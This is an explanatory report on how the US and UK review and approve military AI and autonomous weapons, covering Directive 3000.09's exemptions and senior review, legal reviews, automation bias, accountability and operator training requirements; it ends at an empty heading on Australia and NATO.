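# Safety Reviews and Operator Training for Military AI Systems: Requirements and Results

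## What the reviews and the training are for

Before an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon enters service, some armed forces require officials to review it and its operators to learn what it can and cannot do. A weapon that meets both requirements can still hit the wrong target. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen aboard. The Army had tested the Patriot for years and had trained its crew, but the software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile and the crew fired.

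The most detailed public rules on the subject are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whose stated aim is to make failures rarer and less harmful. The most important failure is an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The original 2012 text, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists when the policy came out, listed possible causes including coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error and "human-machine interaction failures". Inspecting the hardware and software will catch some of these, but others appear only when a person operates the system, so a policy that covered only the machine would not address them.

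### Autonomous, semi-autonomous, and software that only recommends

The Pentagon classifies weapons by what the operator does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states explicitly that how advanced the machine is hardly matters to this classification.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been finding and destroying enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies. So do operator-supervised systems, whose operators can override the weapon while it works. One example is the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles and, under defined conditions, fires without a human pulling the trigger for each shot.

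A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Many guided missiles, for example, steer themselves after launch toward a target that a person has already chosen.

Targeting software finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not fire on them. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project begun in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage faster than human analysts could. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it largely excludes this kind of software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that this is a mistake because software that fuses sensor data and selects targets has become a weapon system in its own right.

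The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is less firm than the definitions suggest, because it depends partly on how operators behave. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as a weapon that an operator supervises, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must still decide whether to engage each target, which would make it semi-autonomous in use. If operators stop weighing that decision and approve whatever the drone proposes, the weapon becomes autonomous in practice, even though its software hasn't changed.

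### Rules and learned behaviour

Older systems such as the Patriot run on rules that engineers wrote. A simplified rule might class an object as a missile if it is diving towards the battery above a certain speed and sends no friendly identification signal. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace how the rules produced it.

In machine learning, engineers collect examples, label them, and adjust a mathematical model until its answers match the labels, instead of writing the rules themselves. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that developers of software that detects submarines must gather and label many images of submarines so that the system can learn to identify one. The designers can measure how often the finished model is right, but they cannot easily tell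 whether it has learned to look for the shape of a hull or for something else that happened to recur in the photographs.

This changes how people predict failures. A tester can read a written rule and work out which harmless objects would satisfy it, and an instructor can teach the answer. With a learned model, the tester has to try many cases and count the errors, and the count applies only to conditions like those in the trial. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants Congress to set limits on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany. Its wrong answers there would look just as confident as its answers on Houston. Retraining can also change which cases the model gets wrong, so the directive requires a system to be tested again when learning changes how it operates.

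The same group contrasts this with the accidents of older systems, whose logic engineers could at least reconstruct afterwards. The contrast is correct but matters less than it seems, because an investigator with the logs and several months can follow the Patriot's rules step by step, while the crew had only seconds. A rule helps an operator only if someone has worked out beforehand what it will do to a friendly aircraft and has taught the operator.

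### Evidence, law and policy

Reviewing a weapon involves at least three separate checks, and a weapon can pass any of them while failing another.

Under Directive 3000.09, testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input. In operational testing, typical users operate the weapon.

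A legal review gives an opinion on whether forces can use a weapon in accordance with the law of war. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that joined the protocol to assess every new weapon in this way. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Defense Department requires legal reviews under its own rules.

In the senior review, top Pentagon officials decide whether to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, meaning operational use. They can consider questions that neither a tester nor a lawyer would settle. For example, a drone that hunts radars over a strait may find them reliably on the test range, and lawyers may agree that it can lawfully attack warships. An official may still refuse it because a neutral state's ships use the same strait and one mistake could widen the war.

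The checks depend on one another. The lawyer's opinion that a weapon can distinguish military targets from civilian ones is only as reliable as the trials behind it, and the official relies on both the opinion and the trials when signing.

### Why approval and training depend on each other

The reviews also assume that operators are trained. Directive 3000.09 requires that the controls be "readily understandable to trained operators". If a weapon passes review with expert operators and then goes to a unit that has had a two-day course, the approval was based on a different combination of weapon and crew from the one in the field.

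Tesla's Autopilot shows what can happen when a system is safe enough only with an attentive operator and nothing ensures that attention. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the case. Autopilot steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. Drivers needed no course or exam to use it. US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings, which drivers could ignore, but it added no training. By April 2024, the regulators had opened a new investigation. Soldiers do get courses, so these numbers cannot be carried over to weapons, but a weapon that depends on an attentive operator could fail in the same way.

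Training also depends on testing. The directive calls for training that lets operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of the system's autonomy in realistic operational conditions". An instructor can teach only the limitations that somebody has found. If no one has tried the software in snow, even a very careful course will contain nothing useful about snow, and the crew will discover the limit during an operation. Poor testing thus produces poor training even when the course is well run, and the people in the classroom can't see the fault.

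### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and her colleagues separate two forms. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction from the machine, and their example is the Patriot. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting output that should be followed. It is also dangerous, as when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though their Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing.

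Both definitions refer to how accurate the machine is, so nobody can diagnose either fault without test results. Those results also have to apply to the conditions where the software is used. Suppose a trial shows that a piece of software recognises 95 of every 100 missile launchers and wrongly flags 1 of every 100 other vehicles. If half the vehicles in the trial were launchers, about 99 flags in 100 were right. Suppose the software then has the same two rates in a district where one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher. Among 100,000 vehicles, it flags 95 of the 100 launchers and 999 of the others, so only about 9 flags in 100 are right. An operator's habit of accepting every flag, which was sensible in the trial, is therefore dangerous over-reliance in the district.

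Operators need to know how often the software is wrong in conditions like theirs. A general warning to be careful does not give them this information and may simply make them averse to using the software. A little training is not obviously better than none. Kahn and colleagues cite behavioural research in which people who knew nothing about a technology tended to fear and reject it, while people who knew a little became overconfident. A short introductory course could conceivably make fearful operators overconfident.

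### Three questions about accountability

When a weapon kills the wrong people, somebody ought to answer for it. An accountability gap is harm for which no person or body can fairly answer, or for which none in practice does. Theorists of responsibility disagree about how common true gaps are. For finding out what went wrong in a particular case, three plainer questions are more useful:

1. Did someone have a clear duty to prevent the harm?
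2. Did that person have the knowledge and the control to meet the duty?
3. Did someone record the facts, and did anyone act on them?

Governments tend to answer only the question of duty. A Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, never with the software. This is clear, but it leaves out the tester who missed a flaw and the official who approved the weapon based on the test.

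Knowledge and control are harder to establish than duty. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm searches for them individually and breaks the law of war in doing so, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The commander certainly had a duty, but had little idea what the swarm would do next and perhaps no way to stop it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, arguing that with less time the operator can only rubber-stamp it. Five seconds allows little control, and the proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, presumably including the Patriot.

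For a report published in October 2026, GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. If nobody monitors a fielded system, neither the people who approved it nor those who train its users are likely to learn of its errors.

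Different failures call for different remedies. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. If nobody was responsible for keeping the school's entry current, the remedy is a rule assigning that responsibility. If someone was responsible but the people approving the strike could not see how old the entry was, new rules will achieve little, and the display or the training has to change. If someone had reported the error and nobody acted on it, the failure lies in how the organisation handles reports.

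### From the 2012 directive to the 2026 order

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted it, published an annotated version of its successor. The 2012 text allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vessels or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select people as targets. Machine learning was only starting its rapid rise, so the directive hardly needed to cover it.

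In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, requiring its use to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" included the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A 2021 memo turned the principles into six tenets of "responsible AI", though the director of the GAO review told NPR that a memo is not a binding instruction. Four of the ten officials in that survey said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets.

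Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. The new version requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles, and it set up a working group to support the senior review. Otherwise it changed little. The Pentagon described the core as unchanged, and Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged that the update clarified the policy more than it altered it. Human Rights Watch (2023) largely agreed and objected for that reason, because it considered the policy an inadequate response to the legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons.

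On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for a training curriculum, within 120 days, on the capabilities and limitations of current AI, but it does not make that training a condition for approving any weapon. The deadline for the directive passed in early September. By law the Secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, and the January 2023 text remains the version outsiders can examine.

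## Deciding which reviews a system needs and who approves it

A military service that wants a new armed system has to determine early whether Directive 3000.09 covers it and whether it needs approval from top Pentagon officials. Most weapons covered by the January 2023 version of the directive, including ordinary homing missiles, do not need this approval. The legal review is separate and has its own rules.

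### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense applies the directive to weapons from design to use in combat, and to both lethal and non-lethal force. It covers armed platforms and guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed drones, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by wire or laser. Mines are excluded too, although a mine explodes without an operator deciding at that moment. The directive also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which is the exclusion relevant to targeting software.

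Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and the phrase does not mean that a person must approve each shot. An officer who sends a radar-hunting drone over a chosen area for a chosen hour might be exercising enough judgment. A large part of the senior review's purpose is to decide whether a particular weapon allows enough human judgment.

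### The flow chart

A flow chart in the directive sorts proposed weapons with four questions:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the system, or do forces intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised system that fires only on equipment, and defends crewed vehicles, ships or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks?
3. Is it an operator-supervised system that fires only on equipment, and defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
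4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as a jammer does?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the programme goes ahead under the ordinary rules for buying weapons. Otherwise, the weapon needs a senior review.

Crewed ships and bases are exempt because a crew under missile attack may have seconds to respond, and people will die if the gun cannot fire without permission. The exemption the Pentagon added in 2023 for uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify this way, because the weapon is protecting hardware while the risk to bystanders is the same. It is also looser, since it applies even when an attack is not sudden or massed. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the change had made it easier to develop a lethal version of Spot, the robot dog. A supervised gun that protects the robot from enemy equipment no longer needs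 senior approval.

All of these categories depend on how forces intend to use the weapon, and the service that wants the weapon states that intention. Pentagon acquisition rules are supposed to make the service document any claim to an exemption before formal development and again before fielding. The service can ask a working group of officials whether its weapon needs a senior review, but it doesn't have to, and the directive doesn't assign an outside office to routinely check the answer. As a later safeguard, commanders in the field may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption unless the senior officials approve.

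### Two approvals and a waiver

The directive requires three officials to approve a weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces. It requires three approvals again before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Any one of the three officials can stop a weapon at either stage.

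For most programmes, formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and finished a preliminary design, so a service may have spent years on a weapon before the officials see it. How the service acquired a weapon does not affect whether it counts as fielded. A prototype counts if a unit takes it to war, but not if the unit tries it out in an exercise.

The directive requires both approvals for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. This seems to imply that a drone that a company developed with its own money and sells as a finished product could need only the approval before fielding. Officials would then first see the design when it was expensive to change.

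| Subject | What the officials verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the actual controls and tactics |
| Limits of time and area | The weapon is designed to stay within them, or else to stop or ask the operator | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of it | No separate check |
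| Failure and tampering | The design minimises both | Protections are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Test results cover realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures, and engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| AI | Plans follow the Pentagon's ethical principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
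| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The officials judge designs and plans at the first stage and evidence at the second. They must also check the training before fielding. The two gaps in the right-hand column are a little surprising, because once a weapon exists, it is easier to judge whether it stays inside its area and avoids harming bystanders. The directive requires testing to cover both, so an official can find them in the test results, but nobody has to verify them separately before signing.

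The working group supports the officials in both reviews. Its members come from the Joint Staff, including the chairman's lawyer, and from the offices for policy, acquisition, research, operational testing, AI and the General Counsel. All must be government employees or serving members of the armed forces, which rules out contractors and outside experts. The Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness, who sets policy for training on these weapons, is not represented.

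In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. Human Rights Watch counts this among the directive's significant loopholes. But a waiver lifts only the senior review, and the directive's separate requirements to test the weapon, have lawyers review it and certify its operators still apply. The waiver clause is one sentence long and does not define what makes a need urgent, so almost any request for a weapon could qualify during a war. It also does not specify when a waiver expires or whom the Deputy Secretary must tell.

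### Four examples

An operator-supervised gun like the Phalanx meets every condition of the exemption for crewed platforms when it defends a destroyer against missiles, because its targets are equipment, the attacks are sudden, and the ship has a crew. The exemption covers only that use. If a commander wanted the gun to fire automatically on people ashore, the three officials would have to approve first.

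A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose an army wants one that will search a valley for any armoured vehicle. The operator chooses the valley and the type of target, but under the directive this does not count as selecting the target. An operator can select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. The munition is therefore autonomous, and because no exemption fits it, it needs approval before development and again before fielding.

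If the same munition can attack only the vehicles that an operator picks out, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. If it keeps its search mode as an option, it still needs the review, because the directive requires it for weapons with both modes. The rule is less clear for a munition whose maker has built the search mode but switched it off, since the exemption depends on whether the weapon has a mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. A service could in good faith call such a munition semi-autonomous even though only a software setting separates it from the autonomous version.

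The classification can also depend on the crew's technique. Some munitions lock on to a target only after launch. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only targets the operator selected. If a crew launches from too far away, the selected tank may have left and another vehicle may be in its place. The munition will then attack a target nobody selected, even though it is still formally classified as semi-autonomous.

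Targeting software is the hardest of the four to classify. Suppose a program on a headquarters server ranks vehicles for attack and an officer passes some of them to an artillery battery. The directive arguably does not cover this program, yet the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that identify possible targets, point them out to operators and prioritize selected ones. The same code would fall under the directive if engineers built it into the launcher, though it is hard to see why the computer's location should matter to the people being attacked.

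Even if the rewritten policy counted such software as a weapon system, as CSIS wants, the ranking program would probably not need the senior officials' review. A person still chooses each target, so the program would be semi-autonomous and exempt from that review. But the change would require the service to test the program as it tests a weapon, and to train and certify the people who use it.

Those duties apply to every weapon that the directive covers, including those exempt from the senior review. The service must test the destroyer's gun in realistic conditions and certify its operators, just as it must for the munition that seeks out armoured vehicles. If a weapon is exempt, however, the service does not have to show the results to three senior officials outside the service. The Pentagon's director of operational testing still approves the test plans for large programmes, but many small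 drones do not fall into that category.

Exempt systems are not especially safe, either. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was defending against missiles under its crew's supervision, and a similar system would probably qualify for an exemption today.

### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Because "means or method" is a broad phrase, a state could reasonably review targeting software under Article 36 even if it does not regard the software as a weapon. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal and expected use and need not imagine every possible misuse.

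The American equivalent is Directive 2311.01, the Pentagon's law-of-war programme, whose current version dates from July 2020. American military lawyers ask whether a specific rule bans this kind of weapon, as one does for poison, whether its design would cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that forces cannot direct it at a military target. Directive 3000.09 also requires the review to cover all applicable domestic and international law, and requires lawyers to review modifications. Exempt weapons need this legal review too.

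Autonomy mostly raises the problem of indiscriminate attack, and unconditional approval or rejection is rarely the right answer. Suppose that in trials the loitering munition recognises armoured vehicles reliably in open desert but mistakes some farm machinery for them. Lawyers might conclude that forces can lawfully use it in the desert but not near villages at harvest time, or that they can use it near villages if an operator confirms each target. Both opinions are sensible, but either will protect farmers only if the operator who launches the munition two years later knows the condition.

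Nobody has a reliable count of the states that conduct such reviews. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its findings or even to disclose that it has a review procedure, and no international body checks compliance. Estimates are usually about 20 states or fewer, out of more than 170 that have joined the protocol. Sweden and the United States set up procedures in 1974, before Article 36 existed, and other states with known procedures include Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. Some states may review weapons without disclosing it. But a great many states buy their weapons, and a buyer that relies on the seller's assurances has not met its own obligation.

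### The record of senior reviews

There is little public evidence on the senior review, and most of it is old. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Human Rights Watch quotes this statement and a Congressional Research Service finding from the same year that no weapon was known to have gone through the process. The requirement was then about seven years old.

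One explanation is that the Pentagon was building no weapons that needed the review. This is plausible because most American weapons of the period either left the choice of target to a person or defended ships and bases. Another explanation is that programme managers avoided designs that would need it. The legal and security site Lawfare reports that some leaders in the department saw the review as a de facto bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. If that view was widespread, some managers may have kept a person in control of targeting to avoid the review, and others may have abandoned useful projects. Neither effect would appear in a count of reviews. The 2019 statement is consistent with all of this, and also with a service wrongly classifying a weapon as exempt, since that weapon would not have been "required" to undergo review.

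The statement cannot describe the years since. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems quickly. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the programme could hasten decisions about lethal autonomous weapons. By then officials had stopped giving even a general answer about reviews. That September, a spokesperson told the defence news site DefenseScoop that the department was always evaluating which reviews potential systems needed, but could not comment on the process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

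Secrecy about a particular weapon is easy to defend, because confirming a review could reveal to an enemy what the weapon does. But the Pentagon could publish totals without exposing any design, so secrecy about those is harder to defend. It could report how many weapons it had reviewed, how many it had refused or approved with conditions, how long the reviews took and how often the Deputy Secretary had waived them. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 requires the Secretary to report to Congress's defence committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. No public version of these reports appears to exist, so outsiders cannot tell whether the senior review has ever stopped or changed a weapon.

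### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The June order, NSPM-11, set a deadline of 3 September for the new directive. In mid-August the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) still showed the 2023 text in *DoW Issuances*, its official list of directives. No replacement appears to have become public since, but one could exist, because the list includes directives that only readers with a department certificate can open, such as one on defences against small drones.

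The order leaves open whether the senior review will continue. The White House requires the new directive to follow the policy in the rest of the order, which calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for reliable, controllable AI and rigorous testing. Officials could cite that policy to justify either abolishing the review or keeping it. The order also promised a classified annex on the same 90-day schedule, so some of the relevant instructions may never become public.

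The administration justifies moving faster by arguing that its predecessors "imposed undue bureaucracy" while rival states kept fielding autonomous weapons with little concern for human oversight. It has applied the same reasoning to weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued a memo in November 2026 meant to shorten approvals for these weapons.

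Counter-drone weapons are a poor reason to abolish the senior review, however. Supervised guns that protect bases from drones are already exempt, so most of the delay in approving them must have other causes. If no weapon had needed the review by 2019, the review cannot have directly delayed many before then. The review can also be waived in a real emergency.

The argument for speed is stronger for the next few years. If the services buy dozens of designs that choose their own targets, and change the software every few months, three very busy Pentagon officials will have to review many weapons twice. The reviews might become slow or turn into a formality. The 2023 text partly addresses this by letting one approval cover later versions that do not differ substantially, but the services have no public guidance on what counts as a substantial difference.

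Within days of the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Hegseth, which DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) made public. He questioned the "compressed" timetable and asked what the Pentagon was doing to protect Americans and allies from the consequences of hasty changes. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego lists six questions, with answers due by 26 June. They include how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and whether the department had studied how an enemy could deliberately cause an accident with such a weapon to persuade allies to withdraw bases or overflight rights. Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that develops these systems, had staff assigned to analyse harm to civilians.

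The question about allies concerns a kind of political risk that only the senior review clearly has room to consider. A drone could perform within its specified error rate and still hit a village in a country that hosts American aircraft, and the United States could then lose its airfield there.

Other critics accept that the policy needs work. Just Security argued in July that the Pentagon should update the directive's definitions rather than overhaul them. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, about two weeks after the deadline, critics warned that AI could propose targets faster than people could authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were mainly concerned about targeting software, which changing the speed of senior review would not affect unless the rewrite also changed the directive's scope.

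The administration has meanwhile been removing a different restraint, the conditions that AI companies attach to their products. Early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. It then acted against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls this action coercive and unprecedented. There are reasonable arguments for letting elected governments, not suppliers, decide how an army fights. But if suppliers can no longer refuse, the government's own reviews matter more, and so does the content of the new directive.

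Congress could write some of the rules into law so that a later Secretary could not change them alone. The Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons for the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The bill went to the full Senate on 15 June, according to Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The panel's approval does not make the provisions law. The House writes its own draft, and negotiators from the two chambers merge the drafts, usually near the end of the year. Provisions often change or disappear during this process.

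The Pentagon is also changing who buys these weapons. Hegseth announced in September 2026 that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Under a memo of 30 November, the command is to begin initial operations on 1 October 2027, and officials are to discuss "service-like authorities" for it with Congress by the end of December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress does not act, the Secretary can delegate the authorities he already has, according to the memo.

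The 2023 directive makes no provision for a command of this kind. It makes the heads of the military departments, the commander of Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies responsible for arranging legal reviews, certifying operators and submitting weapons for senior approval. It treats other combatant commanders as users of weapons that others have developed. If the new command bought its own autonomous weapon, the weapon would still need the approval of the three officials, but no one would be clearly responsible for submitting it to them unless the rewrite assigns that duty.

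## Making training a condition of approval

Many rules on military AI require both reviews and training, but few allow an official to refuse a weapon because its operators are not ready. When training is a condition of approval, a weapon cannot enter service until its crews have learned to use it. Otherwise, it can enter service on schedule even if the training course is unfinished. Directive 3000.09 contains the clearest public example of such a condition, though the condition applies only to weapons that need the senior review.

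### The training clauses of Directive 3000.09

Before forces field one of those weapons, the Department of Defense requires the three senior officials to verify, among other things, that:

- demonstrations have shown that the training, together with the controls, doctrine and tactics, allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgment and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement
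- adequate training exists, someone reviews it periodically, and operators and commanders use it to understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do
- trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off

A weapon can pass some of these checks and fail others. Suppose trials show that an army's loitering munition, which searches a valley for armoured vehicles, sometimes attacks farm machinery. A good course would tell crews this, and the training might then count as adequate. But the controls should fail if the crew's screen does not show whether the munition is searching or waiting. And if crews who know about the problem still launch beside farms in a timed trial, because the procedure leaves them no time to look at a map, the army has not shown that they can exercise judgment.

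The demonstration is the most demanding requirement because someone has to watch trained people use the real controls, and a service cannot substitute a syllabus for that.

The officials do not check training before development, only when the weapon is nearly ready for use. The directive tells the services to develop training as they develop the weapon, but nobody outside the service has to look at the training before that final check. An official who then finds the course inadequate has to hold up a finished weapon, possibly one that a unit is already waiting for.

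Separately, the services must certify that operators are trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. The training must prepare them to exercise appropriate judgment and to follow the law, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so it applies to soldiers who fire ordinary homing missiles.

Even after senior officials have approved a weapon, commanders in the field must use it in a way that is consistent with its design, testing, approval and operator training. If crews have trained with a munition only in open desert, a commander who has them use it in a town is arguably breaking the directive, even if the munition is approved for use in towns.

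### What the directive leaves open

The directive does not define "adequate" training or set a pass mark, minimum hours or an exam. A service could certify that operators "have been trained" by recording who attended, although the stated purpose of the training suggests that they should be able to show some skill. The directive also does not specify how many operators must hold certificates before fielding, so the officials could perhaps sign when one crew is ready and hundreds of others are still waiting for a course.

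The directive does not require programmes to set a pass mark before their final trials. A single mark would make little sense for a policy that covers ships' guns, missiles and small drones, but the Pentagon could require each programme to set its own in advance, so that nobody could lower it afterwards to fit the results.

It is also unclear who checks the certificates. Each service certifies its own operators, and that service is usually the one that wants to use the weapon. The Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness oversees training policy but has no stated duty to inspect a course or audit a certificate. The directive requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to maintain certification processes and curricula for the department's staff who test these weapons, but it provides no department-wide equivalent for operators.

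Commanders need no certificate, although the services must ensure that commanders understand the weapon's limits. For a missile that a soldier aims at a chosen tank, the lack of a certificate may not matter much. For the munition that searches a valley, the most important human decisions are which valley to search and when, and a commander may well make both without the certificate that the soldier launching it would need.

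If a weapon is exempt from the senior review or has a waiver, no senior official checks the training before fielding. On a strict reading, the duty to certify operators has no emergency exception. A unit that loses its certified operators in combat could have a working weapon that nobody is certified to use. Someone would probably fire it anyway, and the directive gives the commander no procedure for permitting or recording this.

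### Britain's broader rule

British policy covers far more systems than US policy and links training to approval more loosely. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to AI across the ministry and the armed forces, from autonomous vehicles to personnel software. It specifically includes programs that recognise objects in surveillance imagery and programs that help staff choose a course of action. The policy therefore applies to an officer who picks targets from a program's ranked list, whether or not the program counts as a weapon.

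In JSP 936, "must" makes an action compulsory and "should" only recommends it. The compulsory training requirements are general. Organisations must give all staff appropriate training and supervision until they are competent, and must bring in outside support where they lack expertise. The recommendations are more specific. When staff work out what training a system needs, they should consider how users will learn its limitations and "calibrate their trust" in it under different conditions. The policy also describes as essential training on unusual cases that put the crew under stress and force them to fall back on other ways of working. A British unit that runs a course without these cases probably does not break the compulsory rule.

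The supervision rule is more flexible than an American certificate, because a new operator can start work beside an experienced one. It also depends heavily on local judgment, because the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI roles when it published the policy. Leaders in each organisation had to decide when someone was competent.

The level of approval a system needs depends on its ethical risk rating. The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or occasionally a minister, approves systems with critical or severe risks. Defence-wide joint committees consider those with major risks, and the individual services and other large organisations can approve the rest.

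The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. This is a possible weakness because training is one of those safeguards. Suppose a team judges that a target-recognition program would create a major risk with untrained users, and that a two-week course would reduce it to moderate. The team could then seek approval inside its own service instead of from a joint committee, even though the course might not exist yet. JSP 936 requires teams to manage risk throughout a system's life, so someone should notice if the course never happens, but no clause expressly cancels the approval.

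Each large organisation also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When developers hand a system over to its users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. That officer could presumably refuse if the operators were untrained. However, these officers do not test or certify systems, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report on the policy.

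The ministry calls its implementation of responsible AI "formative". By October 2025, over half of its organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. That figure is weak evidence about weapon crews, because the 17 organisations with a senior officer include the Oil and Pipeline Agency and a steelmaker, and an ethics course does not teach how a particular system fails. A note issued with JSP 936 describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet meet it are to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

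More detailed guidance has been slow to appear in public. The second part of JSP 936, which is meant to explain how to apply the first, is not publicly available. In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a handbook with templates for recording what each model is for, how well it performs and where it is weak. Whittaker reports in *AI and Defence* that the handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was still in development, and that the handbook treats a lower need for training as one of the benefits of good design. This is sensible, since if a display shows the age of its data, instructors don't have to teach every user to ask how old the data is.

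### Australia and NATO

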